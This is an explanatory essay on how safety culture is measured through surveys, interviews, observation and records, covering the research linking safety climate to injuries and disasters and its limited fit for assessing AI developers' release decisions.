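The index also depends on how random answers are assumed to be distributed. If people are too polite to choose 1 or 2, even those who answer carelessly will choose only 3, 4 or 5. The variance of random answers is then about 0.67 instead of 2, and the first team's agreement score falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Shared politeness could therefore explain most of the team's apparent consensus.

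Another problem is that the version of the index for several items can make a longer questionnaire appear to show strong agreement, even when people disagree just as much about each item. If the average variance is 1.5, the agreement on a single item is only 0.25, but the formula for a ten-item scale gives 0.77.

The intraclass correlation, by contrast, compares the differences between teams with the differences among people in the same team. If everyone in one team answers 4 and everyone in another answers 2, the correlation is 1, because you can work out exactly what a person answered from their team. If both teams contain the same mixture of 2s, 3s and 4s, the correlation is zero or slightly below.

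In Kines and colleagues' trial on 34 building sites, the correlation between answers from people on the same site was between 0.08 and 0.19, depending on the dimension. So at most about a fifth of the variation in answers came from differences between sites. The rest came from differences among people on the same site, including careless answers. Averaging each site's answers reduces this noise. With about 16 people per site, the reliability of the site averages was between 0.57 and 0.79, where 1 would mean no noise.

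A company can have a shared climate even if its intraclass correlation is low. If staff in every team agree that launches come first, the teams won't differ, and the correlation will be close to zero. Researchers would have to compare the company with others to see what its teams have in common.

### What can distort the answers

Some people give flattering answers because they want to look good or are loyal to their employer. Asking what "we" do instead of what "I" do may help, but pride in their team can also lead people to give flattering answers. The agreement index can't detect this, because answers become more alike when people flatter in the same way.

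Fear of being identified can distort results more, because it may be greatest in the companies with the worst problems. Suppose 70% of staff at an open company view its safety favourably, and everyone answers honestly. At a second company only 50% do, but half of the others are afraid and give favourable answers anyway. The second company scores 75% and appears safer. NOSACQ-50 has an item on whether fear of punishment stops people from reporting near misses, but someone with that fear may also be afraid to admit it in a survey.

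A low response rate can bias a survey score even if every reply is honest. If 400 of 1,000 staff reply and 70% of the replies are favourable, the company will report 70%. If only 40% of the 600 who did not reply would have been favourable, the true figure is 52%. The bias could go the other way, since angry employees may be more likely to reply.

Sorra and colleagues expect between 30% and 50% of hospital staff to respond, and suggest weekly reminders, raffles, or lunch for units where at least 75% reply. In Cooper and Phillips' study, the response rate fell from 69% in the first survey to 35% in the second, so a change in the average score could partly reflect a change in who answered. *Methodological issues and pitfalls of short safety culture questionnaires* (Jagtman, Koornneef and colleagues, 2014) describes shortening the questionnaire as another way to get more replies. But a questionnaire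 with fewer items also covers fewer topics, so it may miss more.

Managers can influence survey results, especially if their bonuses depend on the scores. Even without intending any harm, they can hold the survey just after a popular announcement or hint that a bad score will bring unwelcome attention to the team. Sorra and colleagues suggest that hospitals recruit a contact person in each unit, typically a manager or supervisor, to remind staff and hand out paper forms. A nurse might then receive a form about her supervisor from that supervisor. An outside company can collect the answers instead, which may make staff more confident that nobody they know will read them.

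Staff also know most about their own unit. A nurse can judge whether her ward is rushed, but she may not know whether the hospital's directors discuss safety. The hospital survey has a "does not apply or don't know" option for this reason, but the scoring excludes those answers. If 60 of 100 people don't know whether management supports safety and 30 of the other 40 say it does, the hospital scores 75%. In a company where a few executives approve releases in private, a score like this could reflect the opinions of a small minority, many of whom might be guessing.

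### Attitudes and assumptions

Even an honest and complete survey may not measure culture. The Dutch safety researcher Frank Guldenmund argued in 2007 that questionnaires measure people's attitudes but not the assumptions beneath them. He drew on Edgar Schein's theory that an organisation's culture has three layers: what a visitor can see, the values that members profess, and the basic assumptions they take for granted. People answer a questionnaire with what they think or what they believe they ought to think, which belongs to the middle layer. Someone then has to infer which assumptions could have produced those answers.

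Guldenmund examined the surveys themselves and found that their factors seemed mostly to reflect an overall judgment of management, which reveals little about why a company behaves as it does. He also saw a conflict between statistics and culture, because averaging out careless answers takes many respondents, while a culture often belongs to a group small enough for its members to know each other. He still thought surveys were useful as one source of raw material among several.

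Defenders of surveys reply that perceptions guide behaviour. According to Griffin and Curcuruto, employees choose what to do partly based on their shared perceptions of how much safety matters compared with other goals. On this view, a survey doesn't need to reach anyone's deepest assumptions. An engineer who believes that a delay will hurt her career has a reason to stay quiet, whatever the founders assume about risk.

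This defence is convincing for everyday choices by staff, such as whether to report a strange test result. It is weaker for assumptions that nobody notices, such as the belief that a launch goes ahead unless a tester can prove the model dangerous. A survey could measure how widespread that belief is only after someone had noticed it and written an item about it. The defence also doesn't help much with executives' decisions, because executives may not share their employees' perceptions.

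### Interviews and observation

An interviewer can ask what happened the last time a safety test overran, who wanted to wait and who gave way. The answers may reveal an assumption or a conflict that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. The interviewer can also ask for reasons and follow up on vague replies.

Interviews take less of the staff's time than a survey but much more of the researcher's. If 1,000 people spend 12 minutes each on a questionnaire, that takes 200 hours of staff time, but a computer can score their answers immediately. Thirty one-hour interviews take only 30 hours of staff time, but a researcher may need several hours to transcribe and analyse each one. Thirty people may not be typical of the company, and two researchers can draw different conclusions from the same interview. The interviewer also knows who is speaking, so frightened employees have even more reason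 to be careful than in a survey.

Observation shows what people do, which may differ from what they report. At the packaging plant that Cooper and Phillips studied, observers from each workgroup each watched their colleagues for 10 to 20 minutes a day and filled in a checklist. They recorded a behaviour as safe only if everyone in the group was doing it safely, then calculated the percentage of safe observations. The plant trained 48 observers, who would have spent a combined 8 to 16 hours a day watching if all of them were at work.

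People may behave better when they know someone is watching. Staff also replaced any behaviour on the checklist that had been 100% safe for ten weeks with a new one, which kept attention on remaining problems but made scores from different periods hard to compare. A checklist works best for actions that an observer can see, such as wearing gloves. To study a decision about a test result, a researcher would have to sit in on meetings, perhaps for months, and the company would have to let an outsider hear confidential information.

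### Combined assessments

The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that promotes nuclear safety, recommends using several methods together. Its guide *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) describes how a nuclear organisation can combine a survey with interviews, group discussions, observation and document review. The assessment team describes the culture it finds before comparing it with what the agency considers a strong safety culture.

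The main advantage of combining surveys with observation and interviews is that the team can investigate contradictions that a survey alone would miss. If 90% of staff say in the survey that they can challenge a superior, but observers attend ten meetings and nobody does, the team can use interviews to find out why. There may have been nothing to challenge, or people may raise objections in private beforehand.

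An assessment like this can take a trained team months. The team also has to judge how much weight to give each method, since no formula can determine this. Employees who assess their own organisation may share its assumptions and so not notice them. Outsiders are more likely to notice them, but their visits are usually short and managers can prepare in advance.

### Watching the board

Bank supervisors have applied some of these methods to senior leaders. Since the early 2010s, the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, has employed psychologists to study how financial companies' boards behave. The psychologists read minutes, question directors and sit in on board meetings. They may notice that the chief executive speaks first and everyone else agrees, or that the board spends two hours on growth and five minutes on risk.

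Observing board meetings can show what a staff survey can't, because few employees ever see one. It is also the method that comes closest to studying decisions made by a few senior people, such as whether to release a model. But it requires skilled observers with a legal right or an invitation to attend. Directors may hold a more balanced discussion than usual when a supervisor is present, and settle the difficult questions outside the meeting. Supervisors also keep most of their findings confidential, so outsiders can't easily check their judgements.

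### Evidence from records

Tom Reader, Alex Gillespie and colleagues reviewed another approach in *Unobtrusive indicators of culture for organizations* (2020). An unobtrusive indicator is evidence about culture that comes from records or behaviour rather than staff ratings. Researchers can use material that exists for other reasons, such as customer complaints, executives' public statements, internal emails or reviews employees post online.

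Reader and colleagues consider these indicators especially useful where the culture itself makes surveys unreliable, because staff are afraid to speak or no longer notice what is wrong. An AI developer's records could show how often it shortened tests before a launch, or how long it took to answer safety reports. Researchers can also examine records made before an accident, when nobody knew it was coming. Staff surveyed afterwards may remember conditions differently because of the accident.

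Collecting such evidence can take little work once a company has organised its records, but somebody first has to show that an indicator reflects culture. A fall in the number of safety reports could mean that there are fewer problems or that people have stopped reporting them. Online reviews come from employees who chose to write them, often as they were leaving. Reading internal emails invades employees' privacy, and those who know about it may move their frankest conversations elsewhere. If managers learn that the company counts cancelled tests, they can avoid a bad figure by scheduling fewer tests.

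## Whether survey scores predict safety

A survey that misses a company's underlying assumptions would still be useful if workplaces with low scores later had more accidents than workplaces with high scores. Researchers use the term "predictive validity" for how well a score forecasts a later outcome.

In 2004, Cooper and Phillips wrote that researchers had struggled for 25 years to find evidence of a link between safety climate and safety performance. Later meta-analyses found a fairly weak link between safety climate and injuries. Disasters are so rare that the main studies include too few to show whether safety climate is linked to them too.

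### Injuries before and after a survey

Researchers can survey staff and then count later accidents (a prospective design), or compare survey scores with accidents that have already happened (a retrospective design). Retrospective studies are more common because companies already have the accident records, while prospective results may take a year or more.

In a 2006 meta-analysis, Sharon Clarke compared prospective and retrospective studies of safety climate and accidents. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) gives her correlations as −0.33 for prospective studies and −0.22 for retrospective ones. A negative correlation means that a better climate goes with fewer accidents. *Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2018) gives her prospective figure as −0.35 and reports that it came from only six studies, compared with 25 retrospective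 ones.

These correlations are estimates of what researchers would find if questionnaires measured climate without error. Careless answers and badly worded items weaken correlations, so meta-analysts adjust them upwards. A company's actual survey scores will probably predict safety a little less well.

A correlation of −0.33 means that differences in climate account for about 11% of the differences in accidents. The rest comes from other factors, including machinery, the type of work and luck. If a company picked the 50 worksites with the worst climate scores out of 100, about 30 of them would also be among the 50 with the most accidents, compared with about 25 if the scores were unrelated to accidents. The table repeats this calculation for other correlations in this research, assuming that both scores and accident rates follow a bell curve.

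| Size of correlation | Share of differences it accounts for | Sites correctly placed in the worse half, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25 |
| 0.14 | 2% | 27 |
| 0.24 | 6% | 29 |
| 0.33 | 11% | 30 |
| 0.49 | 24% | 33 |

### Why two meta-analyses disagree

Beus and colleagues found the opposite of Clarke. For the shared climate of whole groups or worksites, injuries predicted later climate more strongly (−0.29; 10 studies, 251 groups) than climate predicted later injuries (−0.24; 11 studies, 448 groups).

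They argue that a retrospective study tests whether injuries affect climate, rather than the reverse. Suppose a worker breaks an arm in a machine that should have had a guard. Colleagues who thought management cared about safety may change their minds, and if they fill in a questionnaire a month later, their low scores will partly reflect the accident.

Clarke's meta-analysis also combined studies of individuals with studies of groups, while the one by Beus and colleagues separated them. Among individuals, the correlation between past injuries and climate was only −0.16 (32 studies, 16,011 people). This is not surprising, because luck plays a large part in whether a particular person gets hurt, and two people on the same site can have very different opinions of the same manager.

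Mixing group and individual studies could explain much of Clarke's low retrospective figure. Weighting Beus and colleagues' group and individual results equally gives an average of about −0.22, the same as hers, although her actual mixture may have been different. Beus and colleagues couldn't compare group and individual results for prospective studies because they found only one that followed individuals, with 49 workers.

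The evidence that injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries is fairly weak. Beus and colleagues call the gap between −0.29 and −0.24 very small. Also, items about things other than climate, such as how dangerous the job is, made up 28% of the average questionnaire in the retrospective group studies but only 4% in the prospective ones. Roofers will report more danger and have more injuries than librarians, however much their managers care about safety. In the retrospective studies, questionnaires with more of these items correlated more strongly with injuries, so these items probably inflated the −0.29.

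Christian, Bradley, Wallace and Burke's 2009 meta-analysis of 90 studies supports the focus on groups. It compared personal factors, such as personality and knowledge of safety, with features of the workplace. Personal knowledge and motivation were most closely linked to safe behaviour, but the group's shared climate was most closely linked to accidents and injuries. This fits the view that surroundings matter more than character, though the analysis didn't separate injuries before the survey from injuries after it.

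### What staff think of management

Some parts of a questionnaire predict injuries better than others. Beus and colleagues found a correlation of −0.30 between staff perceptions of management's commitment to safety and later injuries, based on ten studies covering 431 groups. This was the only part of safety climate that they could expect to correlate with later injuries in the same direction in almost all settings. Perceptions of how well people report safety problems predicted injuries equally well, but that result comes from only three studies.

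Past injuries predicted perceptions of management's commitment at only −0.22, less strongly than those perceptions predicted later injuries. This makes it less likely that low scores on management's commitment merely reflect earlier accidents.

A link between low survey scores and later injuries doesn't prove that managers' attitudes cause injuries. A site with old equipment may have had many injuries last year, low opinions of management during the survey, and many injuries again this year. Counting only accidents that happen after the survey doesn't solve this problem unless researchers also account for existing hazards.

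Staff ratings of safety procedures and communication each had a small positive correlation (0.19) with later injuries, so groups with higher ratings tended to have slightly more injuries. These results come from four studies and 96 groups, which is too little data to support much of an explanation, though dangerous workplaces may put more effort into procedures.

The true link between climate and injuries could also be stronger than any of these figures. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or the loss of rewards. Suppose that 20 people get hurt at a site with a good climate and 18 report it, while 40 get hurt at a site with a bad climate and only 16 report it. The worse site will look slightly safer in the official records, so an accurate survey will seem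 to have ranked the two sites wrongly.

### How quickly a score goes out of date

Beus and colleagues found that safety climate predicted injuries less well in studies that counted them over a longer period. *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) examines this within one multinational chemical company. It links 2007 survey answers from 7,467 employees at 42 sites to more than 14,000 incidents in the two years before and the two years after the survey.

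The company sorted incidents by severity. Minor incidents included small cuts that needed only first aid and damage of less than $10,000. More serious ones included broken bones and damage of $10,000 to $150,000. The table shows how much of the difference between sites the survey scores accounted for, after Bergman and colleagues allowed for other influences, such as region and how hazardous each site's chemical process was. Each period starts just after the survey.

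| Period | Minor incidents | More serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| First 2 months | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| First 3 months | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| First 6 months | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| First year | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| First 2 years | 5.4% | 0.9% |

The survey modestly predicted minor incidents for two years, but it lost most of its ability to predict serious ones after three months. A researcher who counted serious incidents over a year, as many studies do, would have concluded that the survey did not predict them.

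Bergman and colleagues recommend surveying staff at least every three months, and perhaps every month, if the aim is to predict serious incidents. The evidence for such a precise limit is weak. With only 42 sites, a few incidents in one month could have produced much of the 10.8%. Because the sample was small, the researchers judged their results by size rather than statistical significance, and they ran dozens of similar analyses, so a few large figures could have appeared by chance. A steady loss of accuracy is also hard to reconcile with a five-year study of workgroups by Neal and Griffin, which they cite. In that study, climate in the second year predicted accidents in the fifth year but not in the third or fourth.

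Still, old scores will probably mislead, because managers leave, some respond to a low score by fixing the problem, and serious accidents change what staff think. In 2026, OpenAI released Astra to selected customers four weeks after concluding that it might have Critical cyber capabilities, so even a survey every three months could have missed the whole episode. But people who have to answer the same questions every month may stop replying or stop thinking about their answers.

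The scores at the chemical company predicted almost none of the difference in near misses, events that would have caused harm had circumstances been slightly different. This is odd, because often only luck separates a near miss from an accident. One explanation is that a good climate prevents near misses but also encourages people to report those that happen, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

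### Questionnaires written for one industry

Researchers can use a general questionnaire such as NOSACQ-50 to compare a bakery with a shipyard, but its items may be too vague to show either what to fix. A questionnaire for lorry drivers can include an item on whether the company cares more about on-time delivery than about their safety. Jiang and colleagues tested which kind predicts safety better, using 120 samples totalling 81,213 people.

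| What the survey scores were compared with | Industry-specific questionnaire | General questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Seeing the job as risky | −0.51 | −0.38 |
| Accidents and injuries | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| Other events, such as errors and near misses | −0.09 | −0.32 |

Industry-specific questionnaires were more closely linked to behaviour and to how risky people thought their jobs were, while general ones were more closely linked to errors, near misses and similar events. The two types also differed in how closely they were linked to accidents, but that difference disappeared when Jiang and colleagues allowed for how dangerous each industry was and whether the accidents came before or after the survey.

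Jiang and colleagues had expected this pattern, because general attitudes tend to predict general outcomes and specific attitudes tend to predict specific ones. Safe behaviour means something different to a dentist and a paper-mill worker, while a broken leg is much the same in both jobs. But the researchers counted any questionnaire that mentioned the industry as industry-specific, so some of the specific items may have been general ones with the word "hospital" added.

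Survey scores correlate much more strongly with behaviour than with accidents, partly because safety climate affects accidents through behaviour. Carelessness usually doesn't lead to an injury, so even a survey that predicted carelessness perfectly would predict injuries much less well. The correlations with behaviour are probably also too high, because people often rate their own behaviour in the same questionnaire.

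Across both kinds of questionnaire, the correlation with accidents and injuries was −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the differences between people. Jiang and colleagues left out studies of group climate because there were too few, so this figure is most comparable to the −0.16 that Beus and colleagues found for individuals. Jiang and colleagues' analysis also implies that the correlation was about 0.13 closer to zero in studies that measured climate before accidents. If that is right, a person's answers predict little or nothing about whether that person will get hurt later. This would contradict Clarke's finding that the link is stronger in prospective studies.

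### From injuries to fires and chemical releases

On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and the drilling company Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. That evening the rig exploded, killing 11 people.

A company can be good at preventing falls and cuts but bad at what engineers call process safety, the control of dangerous processes and materials that could destroy the whole site. A dangerous AI release is more like a process accident than a fall, because it would be rare and technically complicated and would depend on decisions by people who might be far from the harm.

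*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) compared answers to 12 survey items with process accidents (chemical releases, fires and property damage) at 62 sites of a chemical company in the year before the survey and the year after. Bergman and colleagues' study almost certainly covers the same company, since both describe 8,198 replies to a 2007 survey, so the two studies aren't independent evidence.

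Two items predicted some of the later incidents. Sites where staff said routine housekeeping was good had fewer of the more serious chemical releases in the following year (a correlation of −0.42) and fewer minor fires (−0.44). Sites where staff said managers promptly corrected safety problems also had fewer of both (−0.29 and −0.34). Both items ask about things workers can see for themselves, such as whether rubbish has been blocking a corridor for a month, rather than things they may not know, such as whether a pressure valve is sound.

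The item most like a decision right was about whether operators had the power to take corrective action, including shutting equipment down, if a safety device failed. It predicted none of the incidents. Answers to it varied as much between sites as answers to any other item, and more than those on housekeeping. This is evidence against Payne and colleagues' suggestion that the item couldn't distinguish between sites because people at nearly all of them felt they had this power. It's more likely that the power to shut equipment down rarely affects small fires and leaks, or that staff who say they have it don't always use it.

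The positive results also warrant some caution. Payne and colleagues calculated 144 correlations between survey items and later incidents, and only five were statistically significant. Chance would produce about seven if none of the items predicted incidents. All five came from the same two sensible items, and some were strong, so chance is a less convincing explanation. However, the paper doesn't describe adjusting for site size. A large site could have more fires because it has more equipment, and it might also be harder to keep tidy.

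*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared staff surveys with safety records at nearly all US nuclear plants, in an industry with far stricter supervision. Morrow and Barnes worked for the US nuclear regulator, and Koves for the industry's own safety institute. Plants with better survey scores tended to have better safety records at about the same time, but the evidence that scores predicted later performance was weaker.

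Staff at a nuclear plant usually know when the reactor has shut down unexpectedly or the regulator has criticised the plant. A correlation between survey scores and safety performance in the same period could therefore mean that the scores reflect what staff already know. Such a survey can still be useful to a board that hears only good news from its managers.

None of these studies could test whether surveys predict catastrophes. The chemical company's most serious category covered deaths, permanent disabilities and damage of more than $150,000, and there were too few of these incidents to analyse. Predicting small fires may help to predict large explosions if the two share some causes. But Deepwater Horizon's injury record shows that this reasoning can fail badly if the causes are different.

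### Surveys taken before disasters

A few companies happened to survey their staff before a disaster. These cases show different ways a survey can fail to prevent a disaster, but they can't show how well such surveys work in general.

In November 2004, gas escaped from a well beneath Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil platform with more than 200 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but a spark could have destroyed the platform. In *Safety Culture Assessment* (2009), Stian Antonsen compared a staff survey from before the blowout with two investigations from after it. The survey gave a favourable picture of safety on the platform, but the investigations described poor planning, broken procedures and weak assessment of risks.

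The survey may have missed serious problems, perhaps because staff regarded them as normal or answered with what they thought they ought to believe. Hindsight could also have exaggerated the contrast. The investigators knew a blowout had happened and were looking for its causes, and they might have found broken procedures even on a platform that never had a blowout. But hindsight can't explain the whole contrast, because the investigators identified specific failures in planning the work on that well.

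The survey Transocean commissioned on Deepwater Horizon did find a problem. The reviewers visited the rig in March 2010, about five weeks before the explosion. According to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Fifteen percent said there weren't always enough people to do the work safely. The reviewers also warned that Transocean's crews might believe they knew about all the hazards when they probably didn't.

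Yet the same reviewers called the rig relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management. A manager who read only that conclusion would have had no reason to stop work. On the day of the explosion, the crew and BP's representatives on the rig misread a pressure test whose results indicated that the well wasn't sealed. Fear of reprisals may have had little to do with that mistake. BP had also made many of the decisions that the commission criticised, and a survey of Transocean's staff couldn't have measured how BP's engineers made them.

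Boeing's survey asked more directly about pressure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, while it was seeking approval for the 737 MAX. A congressional investigation later reported that 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor.

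The survey came too late to affect some of the most important choices, because Boeing had made the software more powerful earlier in 2016. But it came four months before the approval and almost two years before the first crash. The respondents had formal authority to withhold approval. If nearly two in five of them perceived undue pressure, giving AI testers a veto may achieve less than it seems to, unless the developer also protects them from their own managers.

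| Survey | What it found | Time until the disaster | How it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorre Alpha | Favourable picture | About a year | Apparently missed the problems |
| Deepwater Horizon | Fear of reprisals, but good overall marks | Five weeks | Found one problem, with little time to act |
| Boeing | Undue pressure and fear of reporting it | Almost two years | Found the problem, but the programme went ahead |

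A warning also failed to prevent a fatal explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City. Consultants who studied the refinery's safety culture in late 2004 found that many workers feared a catastrophic accident. The explosion, in March 2005, killed 15 people.

The remedy depends on whether a survey missed a problem or found it and nothing changed. If the staff of Snorre Alpha held back their real opinions, the company needed better questions, stronger promises of anonymity, or observers to watch how people worked. None of those would have helped at Boeing, where employees had already reported the pressure. Someone with authority over the programme would have had to find out which approvals the pressure had affected, and delay them if necessary.

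An investigator can work out whether the survey missed a problem or the company didn't act on it by checking what the survey's written results contained before the decision, who read them and what those people did next. If the results contained no sign of the problem, the survey missed it. If the decision-makers never saw the results, the company failed to pass them on. If they saw the results and carried on, the investigator needs to know whether they had a good reason. A survey can show that 39% of a group feel undue pressure, but that doesn't identify the faulty part of an aircraft, and an executive can't redesign everything in response.

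These cases can't provide an error rate, because investigators went looking for old surveys only after something had gone wrong. Nobody has counted the oil rigs where half the crew thought colleagues feared reprisals and that had no explosion. If there were hundreds, the Deepwater Horizon survey result would have been almost useless as a forecast, even though it looks like a clear warning now. We also don't know how many platforms had scores as good as Snorre Alpha's and no blowout.

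### What a good or bad score means

Even a survey that predicts disasters fairly well will mostly give false alarms, because disasters are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 sites have a disaster in a given year. If the company flags the 200 sites with the lowest survey scores, and 6 of the 10 disasters happen there, the other 194 flagged sites are false alarms.

| Survey score | Sites | Disasters | Chance of a disaster |
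|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Acceptable | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |

In this example, a disaster is six times as likely at a site with a low score, which probably overstates how well the survey predicts disasters. Even so, 97% of the sites with low scores have no disaster, and 4 of the 10 disasters happen at sites with acceptable scores.

A bad score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to conclude that a site is about to have an accident or that its managers are reckless. An investigation costs far less than an explosion, so a 3% chance easily justifies investigating. The scores for individual topics matter more than the total, since a low score for staffing calls for a different response from a low score for honesty about mistakes. Managers should also check whether there has been a recent accident, because staff may be reacting to a problem that the company has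 since fixed.

A good score supports weaker conclusions than a bad one. It means that most respondents viewed safety favourably at the time, and that the site probably has somewhat fewer injuries than a similar one with a bad score. It doesn't show that the site has its worst hazards under control. Fear of reprisals can also inflate a score, whereas employees have less to gain by pretending to be afraid, unless they are in a dispute with management. A large minority who report fear therefore deserve more attention than a favourable average.

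The same limits apply when a company uses survey scores to defend a decision. A good score can't replace a missing test before a product launch, because none of the research shows that staff perceptions reveal whether a particular product is dangerous. A bad score can be more useful. If a third of the testers say they feel pressure to approve things, the board can ask them, without their managers in the room, whether that pressure affected the tests of this product, and delay the launch if it did.

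## Measuring safety culture at AI developers

AI developers have made few public promises to survey their staff about safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve frameworks and credits only xAI's with mentioning employee surveys, and the survey it mentions is not about safety. Developers may still survey their staff privately. Google, for instance, has long run a general staff survey called Googlegeist, but a survey about managers and workload may not show whether employees would report a dangerous test result.

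### What the EU code asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) encourages developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to use safety surveys. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture", and the code lists seven examples of what would indicate one. In one example, anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about large-scale risks, know how to do so, and understand the company's framework. The other examples include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, reporting channels that staff use, and no retaliation against people who inform the authorities.

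These are only examples, so a company can follow the code without running a survey. The culture provision doesn't specify survey questions, a minimum score or a response rate, and it doesn't require the company to publish the results.

The suggested topics also leave out a lot. They cover whether employees know the reporting channel, feel comfortable using it and understand the framework, so a company would get a perfect score even if its employees believed that executives would launch on schedule whatever anyone reported.

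A company can also run a survey for its own sake. Kroll and colleagues warn of organisations that carry out risk-management activities this way, without reducing the risk. An outsider could check for this by asking what the company changed after its last bad survey result.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, presents the culture provision as an addition to the code's formal rules on who is responsible for risk. Those rules are easier to check than the culture provision. For example, a large company is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly if it meets a list of conditions, one of which is that the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or product development. An organisation chart is enough to check that condition.

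The European Commission listed 21 signatories to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* at the start of August 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta isn't on the list, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the EU AI Act.

The safety chapter probably doesn't apply to most of the signatories, because it covers only companies with the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its obligations, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

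### How outside raters score culture

Stelling and colleagues carried out their evaluation for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from practices in AI and in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Three of the criteria concern culture: whether leaders publicly commit to managing risk, whether the company builds awareness of risk into daily work, and whether it protects people who speak up. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on awareness of risk. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, for measures such as regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. Anthropic and xAI scored 50%. Anthropic earned its score with mandatory information security training, which is only a small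 part of safety culture.

xAI earned its 50% for the employee survey. But xAI's framework describes a survey of employees' "views and projections of important future developments in AI", such as capability gains and benchmark results. This is a forecasting exercise. An employee could predict next year's benchmark scores perfectly and still be afraid to tell a manager about a safety problem. xAI also includes the survey in a list of information that it "may publish", so outsiders might never see the results.

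Stelling and colleagues claim only that surveying employees can help to build safety culture, not that this survey measures it. The credit also has little effect on xAI's total. If xAI scored zero on this criterion, its average for culture would fall from 58% to 42%, but culture counts for a tenth of the governance score, so that score would fall by less than two percentage points.

A larger problem is that xAI could score 58% for culture while scoring 0% for board oversight and 0% for having people who can advise and challenge management. Writing that a company takes safety seriously is much easier than giving someone the authority to overrule its chief executive, and companies rated on their documents will tend to get credit for the statement. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. A company with frank, careful staff but a short framework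 would also score badly.

All 780 scores come with published quotations and reasons, so readers can check details such as the xAI survey. A reader who disagrees with a score can work out how much it matters.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grades a wider range of company behaviour in its AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. The index has no separate grade for safety culture. The closest section is governance, where reviewers consider whistleblowing policies and how companies have treated staff who raised concerns.

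The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the bodies that oversee risk at the three companies. It names three internal councils at Google DeepMind that may review plans for responding to dangerous capabilities. The comparison helps identify who could object to a release, but it doesn't show how often anyone does. The information also goes out of date quickly. The institute compiled it in November 2025, and three months later Anthropic replaced the policy it describes.

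### Why a factory survey fits a developer badly

The average opinion of staff is relevant to safety in a factory because thousands of small choices by workers and supervisors determine how many people get hurt. It may be less relevant to whether an AI developer releases a model, since only a few people make that decision.

Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff, five of whom are executives who decide on releases. Everyone rates how far the company puts safety before launch dates, from 1 to 4. If the five executives answer 1 instead of 4, the company's average falls by

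5 × 3 / 2,000 = 0.0075.

Nobody would notice such a small change. If 1,000 randomly chosen staff replied and their answers had a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error would be about 0.035, nearly five times the size of the change. Reporting the executives' answers separately wouldn't help much. Survey organisers often withhold results for groups with fewer than five respondents, so one missing reply would hide the whole group's results. The executives would also know that everyone could guess who had answered.

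Testing whether survey scores predict safety outcomes would be hard, because disasters are too rare to use as an outcome and there are few developers to compare. With twelve companies, a correlation between survey scores and a less serious outcome, such as security incidents, would have to be stronger than about 0.58 to be statistically significant. In workplaces where researchers have measured safety climate before injuries, the correlation is closer to −0.24, and a study would need more than 130 companies to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that weak.

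Researchers could compare teams within one developer. A company with 150 teams could check whether teams with low survey scores later have more near misses or cancelled tests. This might work well for everyday behaviour, but all the teams have the same executives, so the comparison can't show anything about how those executives make decisions.

Owning equity could also affect employees' survey answers. If a listed company published a poor safety score, its share price might fall, and most of its staff would lose money. One person's answer barely changes the average, so deliberate lying is unlikely to be a serious problem. More likely, people whose savings depend on a company find it easier to believe that it is careful. Anonymity doesn't remove that bias, because they would be answering honestly.

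Scores can also improve because critics leave. Suppose 800 of 1,000 employees view the company's safety culture favourably and 200 don't. Half the critics resign, and the company replaces them with 100 newcomers, 80 of whom have a favourable view. The score rises from 80% to 88%, even though nobody who stayed has changed their mind and the company has done nothing differently on safety. The company could detect this by asking departing employees the same questions, or by tracking the same people's answers over time, though tracking individuals would mean giving up anonymity.

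Surveys of AI developers may go out of date even faster than surveys of chemical plants. Within a few months in 2026, OpenAI reorganised its safety leadership, paused some of its training and began to rewrite its framework. An annual survey taken in June would have been out of date by September, because the company had different rules and different people in charge. Fast hiring has a similar effect. If a company doubles in size in a year, half of the people answering the second survey weren't there for the first.

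### What a survey can still find

Safety culture surveys can still show whether staff are afraid to speak up, which teams are worst affected, and whether the problem is getting better, though they can't show how a chief executive will decide.

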